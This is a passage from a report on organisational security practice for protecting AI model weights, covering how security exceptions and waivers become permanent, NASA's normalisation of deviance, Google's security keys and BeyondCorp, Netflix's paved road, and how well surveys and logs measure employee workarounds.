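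Some measures can help whichever explanation is right. After disks went missing in 2003, Los Alamos moved much of the information on its classified disks and drives to secure networks and destroyed the originals, reducing their number from more than 80,000 to about 35,000. During the 2004 suspension, it cut the number to 20,000 and put the remaining disks and drives in 20 libraries run by security specialists. Scientists then had far fewer disks to lose, whatever they thought of security. GAO did not report how long they had to wait for disks at the libraries. An AI company could similarly delete surplus copies of checkpoints and let researchers inspect the rest where they are stored. If the approved access is slow, however, researchers will have a reason to make new copies.

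## Audit records of security exceptions

A *security exception*, or waiver, is formal permission not to follow a security rule, usually for a limited time. An organisation can grant one when it accepts that people cannot follow the rule. The NIH allowed something similar when it let universities miss some requirements if they had a plan to fix the gaps. Someone with an exception is not using a workaround, but the data may be just as easy to steal. That weakness lasts as long as the exception does, which can be indefinitely.

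### From request to closure

An interpretability team at an AI company might need a program that does not run in the protected environment, and so ask to keep a checkpoint on an ordinary research server for six weeks. Its request would identify the rule and explain why the team cannot comply. The IRS, the American tax agency, accepts only two reasons, which are that compliance is technically or operationally impossible or that it is not cost-effective. *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage I.T. Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014) lists these reasons in its summary of an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency.

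The team also writes a risk statement, describing who can reach the server and what a thief could do with the checkpoint. A manager then approves or refuses the request. Approval usually comes with a *compensating measure*, such as restricting the server to three people, which lowers the risk while the exception lasts. It also comes with an expiry date, by which the team must either renew the exception or close it. Closing it means deleting the checkpoint and finding a way to work in the protected environment.

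Officials at the US Justice Department need similar information to waive its security rules for contractors' computers. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Executive Office for United States Attorneys' Laptop Computer* (2014), a request should describe the data, the requirement the contractor cannot meet, anything that reduces the risk, how long the waiver must last and any long-term solution. The official making the request must also accept the risk of harm. That official is then responsible, but wants the contract to go ahead, and much of the harm from a lost laptop would fall on the people whose data it held.

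### How temporary becomes permanent

One of these waivers suggests that an expiry date achieves little by itself. Federal prosecutors hire expert witnesses, who tend to work on their own computers. The office that supports the prosecutors had a waiver from the rule that such computers must be encrypted, but the waiver expired in 2011. The office let these contractors carry on as before, and the department did not issue a new waiver until February 2013. As a compensating measure, the new waiver required encryption of all data sent to contractors, but the office never passed this instruction on to the prosecutors.

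A team gains little from closing an exception, because its work is already running. Suppose a proper repair would take ten eight-hour days, while renewing the exception takes an hour every three months. The team could keep renewing for 20 years before spending as much time as the repair would take.

Meanwhile, other people may come to depend on the exception. A second team might write a tool that reads the checkpoint from the research server, and a third might use that tool for nightly tests. Neither team requested the exception, and they may not know about it, but closing it would interrupt their work too. The repair therefore takes more work, while renewing the exception still takes an hour.

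The approver usually sees one case at a time. A manager who would have refused a two-year exception may think another six weeks is reasonable if nothing went wrong during the last six. The form is also unlikely to list the other exceptions already in force. Anyone at the IRS would have had difficulty counting them. TIGTA found that the agency did not require staff to document their reasons for granting exceptions, and that managers could accept risks through separate processes without the cybersecurity department knowing. The agency tracked exceptions in a basic ten-column spreadsheet, according to Nextgov's *Risky Business at IRS When It Comes to IT Security, IG Finds* (2014).

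### Overdue repairs and expired approvals

US agencies must keep remediation plans for known security weaknesses, with a deadline for each repair. A weakness that remains after its deadline is in effect an exception that nobody has approved. The IRS had more than 500 late plans in 2023, according to Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023). Some weaknesses may never get a plan. OPM OIG (2025) examined the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employees' records, and found more than 740 security controls that 35 systems did not fully satisfy, but only 208 open plans. One plan can cover several controls, so the number of weaknesses without a plan is uncertain.

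Agencies do complete many repairs. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported that it had fixed 215 of 442 weaknesses in five systems by October 2024 and 379 by July 2025, according to GAO. It was slower to fix problems with its overall security programme, completing 20 of 55 planned actions. In one system, a high-risk weakness was 15 months past its deadline and the department had not set a new date.

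Agencies must also authorise their computer systems, and these authorisations expire much as exceptions do. Federal News Network reported that auditors found 136 programs at the Department of Homeland Security, some of them secret or top secret, running on expired authorisations. In fiscal year 2016, the department had 79 unclassified systems with expired authorisations, according to HSToday. MeriTalk reported that four of six systems at a State Department technology office had expired authorisations. An expired authorisation means that nobody has recently accepted responsibility for a system's risks, though it does not prove that the system is insecure.

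Postponing renewals can also make later reviews worse. In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire through fiscal 2016, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. Eighteen major systems later lacked a current authorisation, and the agency began a "sprint" to catch up, Federal News Network reported. But the assessors lacked enough accurate information to make valid decisions about the risks, according to GovConWire (2017). A rushed review can therefore produce a new authorisation that is no better informed than the expired one.

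These figures show that exceptions and repairs often run past their deadlines. Most of the audits do not report how many closed on time, so the figures do not show what share ran late. Auditors also rarely establish why deadlines were missed. The DOJ waiver could have lapsed because renewal was too much trouble, the repair was too expensive or somebody forgot.

### Permissions that nobody removes

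Individual employees' permissions can build up in the same way. An engineer who moves from training models to evaluating them, and later to interpretability, may gain permissions with each move and lose none. Usually nobody is waiting for a manager to remove access, as somebody is when a manager grants it. The NSA's number of privileged users kept rising even after the agency had made some of them reapply, which is consistent with this pattern.

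Many systems manage permissions through groups, and each group has an owner who decides who belongs to it. In TIGTA's *Platform Management Needs Improvement* (2021), the IRS promised to ensure that former employees did not own groups and that owners did not belong to the groups they controlled. A group whose owner has left may have nobody to remove its members, and an owner who is also a member can approve their own access.

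Periodic access reviews are supposed to correct this. Every few months, managers receive a list of their staff's permissions and confirm which ones are still necessary. A manager with 12 employees who each have 40 permissions must check 480 entries, which takes eight hours at a minute each, whereas approving the whole list takes seconds. Managers who remove a necessary permission get an immediate complaint, but leaving an unnecessary one rarely has a visible effect. They may also have no record of why someone needed access. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that some managers of missile-defence data did not require a written reason before granting or increasing access.

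Security specialists often complain that managers approve nearly everything in these reviews. None of the audits above measured the approval rate, and a high rate would not prove carelessness. If 98% of permissions are necessary, a careful manager will approve 98% of them. A company could test how carefully a manager reviews the list by adding ten harmless permissions that it knows are unnecessary and counting how many the manager removes.

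### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA engineers came to accept a dangerous fault in the space shuttle. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making process.

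Under the original design, engineers expected no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared on an early flight, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. They accepted more damage on later flights. Vaughan told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) that seven of nine flights in the year before the accident had O-ring erosion, which by then looked routine. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, meaning that people gradually come to treat departures from a standard as normal. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan objected that the comparison implied that the engineers were knowingly reckless, when they believed their analysis had shown that the shuttle was safe.

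After a flight in 1985 damaged a backup O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six consecutive flights before *Challenger*'s last, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The senior officials who reviewed that last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Some members of the commission thought NASA had waived its requirements recklessly, but Vaughan found that NASA's rules provided for such waivers, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Both accounts can be right about the facts, since managers can follow a procedure that leaves their superiors uninformed.

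The comparison with security exceptions works well for repeated renewals. Each approval extends the last one slightly and seems justified because no disaster has happened. But a run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 48% chance of 24 successes in a row. For an AI company with a checkpoint on an ordinary server, a period without known incidents is even weaker evidence, because engineers could inspect damaged O-rings after a flight, while a thief may leave no sign of having copied a file.

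Vaughan's account fits secret workarounds less well. NASA's engineers recorded the damage and analysed it, whereas a researcher who quietly opens a stray checkpoint may know that this breaks a rule. The account fits better when a whole team has adopted the practice and newcomers don't see it as a deviation.

### What a second approver adds

Weight-access rules often rely on a second person to approve an exception or to take part in two-party authorization. If two approvers judge independently and each catches 80% of unjustified requests, together they would miss only 4%. If the second approves whatever the first approved, they would miss 20%, the same as one approver.

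NASA had many approvers, but they were not always independent. According to the Rogers Commission, before *Challenger* the shuttle programme's manager approved a change in the booster joint's official risk classification after a phone call with Mulloy, without convening the review board. Similar weaknesses remained when a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke apart in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one safety official was supposed to independently assess his own activities. Safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for funding and usually had less information than the engineers whose work they reviewed, so they could either approve the work without much scrutiny or challenge it at a disadvantage.

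VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) criticised the Department of Veterans Affairs because people who supported its computer systems also assessed the systems' security. An independent group could assess only a small portion of the systems up for authorisation each year. The department rejected the recommendation for more independent assessment, arguing that federal standards do not require it for every control.

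A second approver at an AI company therefore needs enough time and knowledge to judge a request, and must be able to refuse without harming their own project. Time may be the hardest to provide. If 40 researchers each request access four times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks would take one person eight hours a day. A careless approval still leaves a record, but the company should not count it as a review.

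The best figures in favour of independent approval come from rocket launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, checks US Air Force launches independently of the people responsible for the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of launches checked this way failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The board credited the corporation with significantly reducing engineering errors, although differences between the rockets and their budgets could explain part of the gap.

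### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The DOJ waiver had an expiry date, but nothing stopped the contractors when that date passed. Under *automatic expiry*, the system would withdraw access on the expiry date unless someone renewed the exception. None of these audits tested automatic expiry for exceptions. NERSC's 24-hour SSH keys show that it can work for logins, but withdrawing an exception could halt work that other teams depend on. Managers might then extend all exceptions at once, as OPM did with its authorisations. Automatic expiry also cannot erase a checkpoint that someone has already copied elsewhere.

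Giving each exception a named owner has some indirect support. In October 2015, the IRS put one office in charge of closing its responses to audit recommendations, and TIGTA later noted a significant improvement in the paperwork. But the IRS had fully carried out only 13 of 23 cybersecurity repairs that it had marked as closed. In a later check, TIGTA (2024) found that the IRS had fully carried out 19 of 20. Neither sample was random, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. An owner should also have to show that the weakness is gone, not just submit a form, and someone must take over when the owner leaves.

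A cap on open exceptions would force managers to close an old one before approving another. None of the audits tested a cap either, but NASA's experience shows why a company might want one. When *Columbia* was lost, NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical components, and more than 36% of these waivers had gone ten years without a review. A two-year review then cut the total number of waivers, including less critical ones, from nearly 6,000 to about 500 (Kelly, 2005, *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*). Many of the discarded waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew, so safety did not improve in proportion, but managers could now see the important risks more easily. But staff could satisfy a cap by merging exceptions, and people whose requests it blocked might turn to workarounds.

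Short-term access grants prevent permissions from building up because each one ends after a task or a few hours. These audits did not compare short-term access with standing access. The main danger is that reviewers who receive frequent requests will approve them by reflex. An AI company could reduce this risk by automatically approving routine inspections inside the protected environment and reserving human review for unusual requests, such as copying a checkpoint out.

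Frequent requests for the same exception can also indicate that the rule is faulty. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals, where clinicians' reasons for break-the-glass access revealed legitimate needs that the rules did not allow for. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, offers some further support. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that SUBSAFE's requirements were clear and achievable and that the programme granted few waivers. An organisation can learn from requests only if it records the reasons for them, which the IRS had not required.

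However, a common request can still be unsafe. O-ring damage became common before it destroyed *Challenger*, and a company that relaxed a rule whenever enough people wanted an exception would be normalising deviance as a matter of policy. It should instead look for a safer way to meet the need, and have someone outside the project decide whether to change the rule. Under SUBSAFE, project managers can adjust a requirement only with approval from both the organisation responsible for it and the one that checks compliance.

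## Company deployments of low-effort controls

An organisation needs fewer exceptions if its secure way of working is also the easiest. Some technology companies have built controls on this principle, and Google has published the most about the results. Google's controls affect how employees sign in, which internal systems their computers can reach and how they write software.

### How a security key defeats phishing

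One-time codes, a common second step in multi-factor sign-in, don't stop phishing, because a phishing site can ask for the code as well as the password and pass both to the genuine site within seconds. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues assumed that most people would fall for a good imitation of a site they used, so they designed a sign-in method that would still be safe if they did.

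A *security key* is a small hardware device that uses cryptography to prove a user's identity. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key generates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. The site stores the public number, and only the key can use the private one. At each later sign-in, the site sends a *challenge*, a random string of characters. The browser passes this to the key with the address of the site the employee is visiting. If the address matches the one from registration, the employee touches the key, which signs the challenge with the private number. The site then checks the signature with the public number.

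Suppose an employee follows a link to bamk.com instead of bank.com. The fake site can obtain a real challenge from the bank and forward it to the employee's browser. But the browser gives the key the address bamk.com, and the key has no private number for that address, so the key returns an error. The employee may already have typed the password, but has no code to hand over. Keys give less protection against malicious software on the employee's computer, which can misuse an account while the employee is signed in.

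### Google's switch from codes to keys

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees. Most had previously used a similar USB device that typed a one-time code. With the old device, they had to click on the right box, touch the device and submit the form. The new key replaced these steps with one touch, and most employees received one small enough to leave in the computer.

Commercially available security keys took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to sign a challenge. When Lang and colleagues compared complete sign-ins over two days, including typing the password, employees with keys were much faster than those with codes. About 3% of sign-ins with codes failed, and none with keys did. At that rate, 50,000 people signing in with codes once a day would have 1,500 failures a day.

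Requests for technical support rose slightly as Google handed out more keys, then fell. Codes led to more requests than keys did throughout this period. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Google bought about two keys per employee, one for each computer, so it spent more on hardware than before.

Lang and colleagues worked for Google and had developed the keys themselves. The two-day sample may also have overrepresented people who signed in often and so were well practised, but Google asked both groups to sign in equally often, which makes the comparison fairer.

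The effect on phishing is harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that would have succeeded without security keys. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring the keys. Google did not give an earlier rate for comparison.

In 2022, attackers sent similar phishing texts to staff at several technology companies. At Twilio, they used stolen login details to get into internal systems. Cloudflare reported that three of its employees had also typed their passwords into a fake page, but that its security keys kept the attackers out. Because people made the same mistake at both companies, this suggests that the keys, rather than more vigilant staff, protected Cloudflare.

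### Complaints, lockouts and recovery

Universities have studied compulsory two-factor sign-in more openly than companies have, mostly with phones rather than security keys. *"It's not actually that horrible"* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) followed its introduction at Carnegie Mellon University. People found it annoying but fairly easy to use, and thought it made their accounts safer. Those required to adopt it differed less than expected from volunteers.

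How widely a university applies the requirement also matters. In *How Mandatory Second Factor Affects the Authentication User Experience* (2020), Abbott and Patil surveyed people at a large public university as it extended the requirement in stages. Opinions did not change significantly when the requirement covered systems with sensitive personal information, but they worsened when it was extended to the single sign-on service that people used for ordinary work. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, because each sign-in took the same effort but people had to do it more often and with less obvious reason.

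*Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) examined tens of millions of records from two public universities. People failed or abandoned more than one in twenty attempts at the second login step. The burden on users depended heavily on how long the system remembered a device and how many separate services required a sign-in, so a university could reduce it without changing the second step.

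Account recovery is difficult because anyone can claim to have lost a phone. A helpdesk that restores access too readily can let in an attacker, while one that is too strict locks out legitimate staff, who may then borrow a colleague's account. A spare security key avoids much of this problem, provided the employee stores it separately from the main one.

*Passkeys* use the same kind of cryptographic signature as security keys, but people can store passkeys on a phone or laptop and unlock them with a fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft made new consumer accounts passwordless by default in May 2025. It reported that about 98% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 32% of password sign-ins. The gap may exaggerate the benefit to legitimate users, since the failed password attempts could include guesses by attackers.

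OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that turns off passwords and requires passkeys or security keys. The setting also shortens sessions, so users sign in more often. It disables account recovery by email or text message, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access, so a user who loses every backup may lose the account. From June 2026, OpenAI required the setting for individuals with access to its most permissive cybersecurity models, while organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in resisted phishing. These rules apply to customers. An employer can be less strict about recovery because it can check an employee's identity in person.

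### Access decided at each request

Verifying an employee's identity at sign-in does not show whether their laptop is safe. Companies have traditionally trusted computers on the office network and required staff elsewhere to connect to that network through a VPN, an encrypted link. Google (2019) explained that this arrangement had become a problem by 2011, partly because more employees were working from homes, hotels and coffee shops.

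Google replaced its privileged internal network with BeyondCorp, a system of *context-aware access* that grants or denies each request based on the user's identity, the device's condition and the sensitivity of the resource. Connecting from the office no longer gives a computer any extra access.

The system depends on an inventory of devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google combined data from more than 15 sources, such as security scanners and purchasing records, and processed about three million changes a day. Software uses the inventory to assign each device a trust level, and each internal service requires a minimum level. The table simplifies the paper's examples.

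| Condition of the device | Access |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, up to date and with consistent records | Sensitive services |
| Missing some non-critical updates | Some business applications |
| Infected or missing a critical update | Repair services only |
| Reported lost or stolen | None |

Employees reach these services through an *access proxy*, a gateway that checks every request. If an engineer opens a billing system from a hotel, the proxy identifies the engineer and the laptop, compares the laptop's trust level with the billing system's rules, and allows or blocks the request. If the laptop's trust level later drops, the proxy can block the next request even though the engineer is still signed in.

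A central gateway also makes rules quick to change. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google responded to a newly discovered flaw in plug-ins shipped with the Chrome browser. Google added a rule that sent anyone with an outdated browser to a page with update instructions, and the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

Employees usually do not have to start a VPN or judge whether a network is safe, but those with highly trusted devices have to confirm more often that they are present. Google gave each device the lowest trust level its user needed, which also kept these interruptions to a minimum. Ladenheim and King, two Google engineers, wrote that the extra restrictions on highly sensitive systems did not usually confuse staff, because few people used those systems. Those who did could still find the restrictions burdensome, especially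 if they worked on such systems all day.

### Finding what would break

Any program that needed a direct connection to an internal server would have stopped working on Google's new network. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains how the company looked for these programs before it enforced the new rules.

The company first analysed a sample of the traffic on its network, then put a simulator on employees' computers. The simulator recorded every connection the new rules would block, but let it through. If a computer's log showed no conflicts over time, the system automatically moved that computer to the new network. The simulator could also enforce the rules, so teams could test them and quickly turn them off if their work stopped.

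Shared network drives were among the main problems because they lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved employees' home folders to their own computers, with automatic backups. Some design software relied so heavily on network drives that its users needed special arrangements. The search also uncovered unauthorised traffic and services that Google had supposedly shut down. An AI company could use the same method to find which research tools a new weight-access rule would break, and perhaps some existing workarounds.

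Google allowed temporary exceptions for essential services only if their owners had a concrete plan to replace the incompatible parts. According to Osborn and colleagues, the system required every exception to have a named owner and an expiry date. This put pressure on the people who maintained a service and could fix it, rather than on its users. Google's experience shows that a large company can make exceptions expire automatically, but it doesn't show how many the company closes on time.

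Once Google had fixed the most common problems, it began moving everyone at each site by default, except people whose jobs depended on software that still didn't work. Employees with an urgent deadline could postpone their move on a web page. More than half of the company's devices moved within a year after the automatic moves began, although the whole programme took much longer.

BeyondCorp initially accounted for 0.8% of the problems that reached technical support, and later for 0.3%. Peck and colleagues also reported 30% fewer support problems than for similar changes at Google. These figures suggest that the move to BeyondCorp caused little disruption, but they would not include problems that employees worked around without reporting.

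Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) reported in *BeyondCorp 5* that Google's proxy returned about 12 million refusal pages a day. Google linked these pages to a portal that explained why the request was refused and how to fix the problem. If an employee had to belong to a particular group, the portal named the group and linked to the page for joining it. Depending on the user and device, the portal withheld some details that could have helped an attacker.

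Many new Google employees asked for VPN access they did not need because they were used to needing it elsewhere, so Google began explaining BeyondCorp at orientation. It also emailed anyone who had gone 45 days without using the VPN for a service that required it, and withdrew their access 30 days later if that did not change. People may stick to a harder method out of habit until someone tells them about the easier one.

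Employees could now lose access because a typing error in the inventory, or a part swapped during a repair, made a safe laptop appear untrustworthy. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched data for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of people out of applications they needed.

### Netflix's approved platform

An *approved platform*, which engineers call a paved road, is a supported set of tools with security built in, meant to be the easiest way to work. In Heavybit's *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*, Netflix's then head of security described the company's approach as "guardrails instead of gates". Guardrails let work continue within limits the security team has set in advance, whereas a gate stops a project until the team has reviewed it.

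Netflix's security team worked with other engineers to build sign-in and other protections into a shared gateway called Wall-E. Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On* quotes Netflix's account of the results. A team with no unusual security needs could go from an empty project to a finished application on the internet in just under ten minutes. Automatic setup and a shorter security review saved developers days or even weeks per application. Many developers did not care that the gateway had begun as a security project.

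Netflix's security team could not force anyone to use the gateway, but many teams adopted it anyway, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Netflix used similar incentives with its standard sign-in library. According to the newsletter's summary of a talk by the company's security staff, the library was also easy to debug and gave developers useful records of who was using their applications (tl;dr sec), so developers who wanted only the records got the security too.

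Netflix also tried to spare developers from making decisions about permissions. McPeak, a security engineer there, explained that developers want to work fast and often give their software very broad permissions. Having security staff review every application by hand would slow everyone down, and it is hard to know in advance what an application will need, so Netflix gathered data on what applications did and used automation to adjust their permissions.

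### Safe libraries at Google

Google applied the same idea to the code itself. It wanted to prevent flaws such as *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. For example, a search page might display a visitor's search words. If the page does not make this text harmless first, an attacker can send someone a link whose "search words" are a program that steals information from the site.

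Programmers can prevent this by checking text before they display it, but the text may have passed through several servers and databases written by other people. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, by Wang, Bangert and Kern, describes a method that does not depend on programmers remembering to check. Google made its *compiler*, the software that prepares code for use, reject the commands that can cause the flaw, and supplied safe replacements that accept text only if an approved function produced it.

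Programmers learn of a problem while they are still writing the code, unlike the developers in earlier interviews who ignored late and unreliable warnings. They also can't forget to run the check, because Google does not accept code that fails to compile.

One of the first teams to adopt the method worked on a large web product. The product had ten reported flaws of this kind in the year before adoption, two during the year of adoption and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and the team was especially willing to follow the rules. But across Google, a growing share of the reported flaws came from old code that did not use the safe functions, even as the company reduced the amount of such code, which suggests that the method also worked more widely.

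Programmers could ask security experts for an exemption if the safe functions did not meet their needs. Although tens of thousands of engineers worked under the rules, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week on average over about four months. They rejected some because a safe function could already do the job. If each request took an hour to review, one person could handle them all in less than a working day a week. Staff at the Norwegian hospitals, by contrast, used their general exception far too often for anyone to review every case.

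Google later reported even stronger results. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) reports that hundreds of complex web applications together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google applied a similar method to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Hundreds of applications using its safe database tools had gone more than a decade without a reported case.

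Kern also described how Google's Android team began to favour programming languages that prevent most memory errors. These errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most existing code was still in older languages. The percentages alone do not show how many memory errors the team prevented, because a share can also fall when other flaws become more common.

A determined programmer could get around the database protection by building a dangerous query one character at a time from approved pieces. Kern considered this a minor problem at Google because such code would look obviously wrong to any trusted developer. Safe libraries prevent accidents but are not designed to stop malicious programmers, so for model weights they would have to supplement controls such as two-party authorization, which also guard against theft.

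### What platforms do to speed and stability

DORA, a research programme on software development, has surveyed people at many organisations about internal platforms, including approved ones. Google Cloud runs DORA, so its evidence is not fully independent, but some of its findings are unfavourable to platforms.

In DORA (2024), 89% of respondents used an internal platform. Team productivity was 6% higher where an organisation had a dedicated platform team, and productivity was 5% higher where people could use the platform without another team's help. However, platform users had 8% lower throughput, which measures how quickly they deliver software changes. TechTarget reports that stability was also 14% lower, meaning that more changes failed and needed further work.

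A developer can feel more productive while the organisation delivers changes more slowly, for example when code is quicker to write but must then pass through more automated stages. The losses were a particular risk where organisations required the platform for every stage of an application's life. Companies with complicated software may also be more likely to build platforms, in which case platform users would have lower throughput even if the platforms helped. The survey covered general platforms, so it does not show how much of the difference was due to security.

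DORA's *Platform engineering* warns against a rigid "golden cage" that ignores differences between teams, such as data science and mobile development teams. A platform that simplifies launching a standard web application might make an unusual experiment harder to run.

### Less effort and fewer decisions

In every successful case, the secure method took less effort than the one it replaced, or only slightly more. Employees touch a security key instead of copying a code, open a service without starting a VPN, or use a gateway that also makes applications launch faster. Hospital badges appeal to clinicians for much the same reason.

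These controls also leave people with few security decisions. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) illustrates this with an extension cord that has a plug at both ends. The cord would carry electricity, but anyone who plugged it into the wall first would expose live prongs at the other end. A warning label would depend on the user reading and remembering it, whereas replacing one plug with a socket removes the danger whatever the user does first.

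Google's employees complied partly because the controls took little effort, but also because they had little choice. Google eventually required security keys, moved devices to the new network by default and made unsafe code fail to compile. Netflix's gateway is better evidence that people will choose a secure method because it is convenient. Google's cases suggest instead that a company can close off an insecure method with little disruption if it first provides a good replacement. Scientists at Karlsruhe had no such replacement when their supercomputers first reopened without SSH keys.

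### How far the successes can be trusted

Companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, so the published cases probably make low-effort controls look more reliable than they are. In the talk *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, Thomas (2022), a Netflix security engineer, acknowledged that some attempts at a paved road lead to dead ends. For example, Dropbox's security team thought its secure tools were well designed until it tried to install them in other teams' code and found them awkward to use and hard to adopt (tl;dr sec). If the team had only sent out instructions, it might have blamed developers for ignoring them.

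Most of the favourable figures also come from employees of the companies that built the controls. Some, such as failed sign-ins and exemption requests, are counts that leave little room for interpretation. Google pays outsiders to report flaws in its products, which makes the low number of reports more credible. But none of the figures measures workarounds directly. An employee might sign in with a security key every morning and still email a restricted file to a personal account.

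Google and Netflix had so many users for their internal tools that even small time savings per user could justify the work of building them. Suppose a tool takes five engineers a year to build and saves each user ten hours a year. With 20,000 users, it saves 200,000 hours a year, the working time of more than 100 people. If it has only 100 users, it saves 1,000 hours a year and takes about nine years to make up the time spent building it. A small AI company would therefore struggle to justify building its own version of BeyondCorp on time savings alone, although preventing one leaked checkpoint could be worth far more. It can easily buy security keys, some of which sold for as little as $6 when Lang and colleagues wrote their paper.

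Work that the platform does not support is a bigger problem for research. Google's design software needed special arrangements, and Cittadini and colleagues described frequent trouble with third-party programs, which were often designed for a direct connection to a server. Wang and colleagues thought their method was easiest to adopt where everyone used the same tools and kept all the code in one place. Machine learning researchers often try new tools and write code for a single experiment, so they may need something unsupported more often than a team building a standard web application.

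A researcher who does 20 tasks a week on a platform that covers 95% of them would still have about one unsupported task every week, even if the platform looks almost complete to the people who built it. The easiest way to finish that task might be a workaround. Google's exemption service gave programmers an approved way to handle such cases, and it remained manageable because the safe functions covered nearly everything else.

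## How well interviews, surveys and logs measure workarounds

Google's counts of failed sign-ins, support requests and exemptions do not show how many employees worked around its controls. To find out, a company can interview staff, survey them anonymously, watch them work or analyse its telemetry, but each method has gaps.

| Method | Best at detecting | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Why people depart from a rule | How many people do |
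| Anonymous surveys | Roughly how many people do | Whatever people have forgotten or will not admit |
| Observation | Habits that people no longer notice | Rare events, and anything people avoid doing in front of an observer |
| Telemetry | How often something happens on monitored systems | Reasons, and anything that happens elsewhere |

The 118 interviews at the energy company showed why people shared accounts but could not show what proportion of employees did. The Dutch survey of shadow IT produced percentages, but because it was anonymous, nobody could check the answers against respondents' computers. The Norwegian hospital logs gave exact counts of exceptions, but only for people who used the official system.

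Workarounds can also look like normal use in logs. Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital where doctors had to sign death certificates with a thumbprint. The thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate. In a log, all the signatures would look valid. Another record system did not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner, even for patients already taking one. Clinicians ordered a second dose, logged out, then logged back in to cancel it. Someone reading the log might think a careful clinician had corrected a mistake.

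### Whether people describe their own behaviour accurately

In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), Wash, Rader and Fennell compared survey answers with behaviour records collected from 122 people over six weeks. The answers correlated with the records for relatively few behaviours, most of which involved a specific action that people took regularly. People may remember these actions better because they have to do something, whereas much security behaviour happens in the background of other work.

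For *Understanding Password Choices* (2016), Wash, Rader and colleagues recorded the passwords that 134 students at an American university typed into websites over about six weeks. They also asked the students how often they used good passwords, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". The answers had a correlation of 0.19 with the average strength of each student's passwords, accounting for only about 4% of the variation. Each extra point on the scale corresponded to an increase in strength about equal to replacing one letter with a number.

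The students were no better at describing whether they used different passwords for different accounts. Their answers had a correlation of −0.12 with actual reuse, which was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. Vague questions may partly explain this, since people can disagree about what a good password is. The logs were also imperfect, because students could turn off the recording and the software could not detect whether a login had succeeded.

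People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so such errors don't simply cancel out in a large survey. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared 517,932 records of software updates with 2,092 survey responses to the same update messages. Survey respondents said they would update within a week, while most users in the records took a few weeks. The comparison cannot show who exaggerated, because these were different groups of people. But the gap was consistent enough that Redmiles and colleagues thought researchers could correct for it. They found no such consistency when the questions depended on details of the message, such as whether it mentioned a restart.

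A survey correction that is right for the average person may still be wrong for particular groups. In *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019), people whose measured behaviour was less secure gave more definite answers and reported safer behaviour than security-aware people did. A company that compares teams by survey could therefore rank a careless team above a careful one.

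Even technical staff can give unreliable accounts of their own behavior. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) tested people working in IT on the certificates that identify websites. Fifty-five participants said their trust in a certificate depended partly on how long ago it had expired, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate.

Some questionnaires predict behaviour. *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* (Sawaya, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Egelman and others in which people who reported more awareness of online risks were less likely to fall for phishing. The paper's own questionnaire covered more topics than an older one and was somewhat better at predicting three behaviours, such as keeping an operating system up to date. But few people would fear punishment for admitting to an outdated operating system, whereas a researcher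 who has broken a weight-access rule has a reason to hide it.

### Dishonest answers and randomised response

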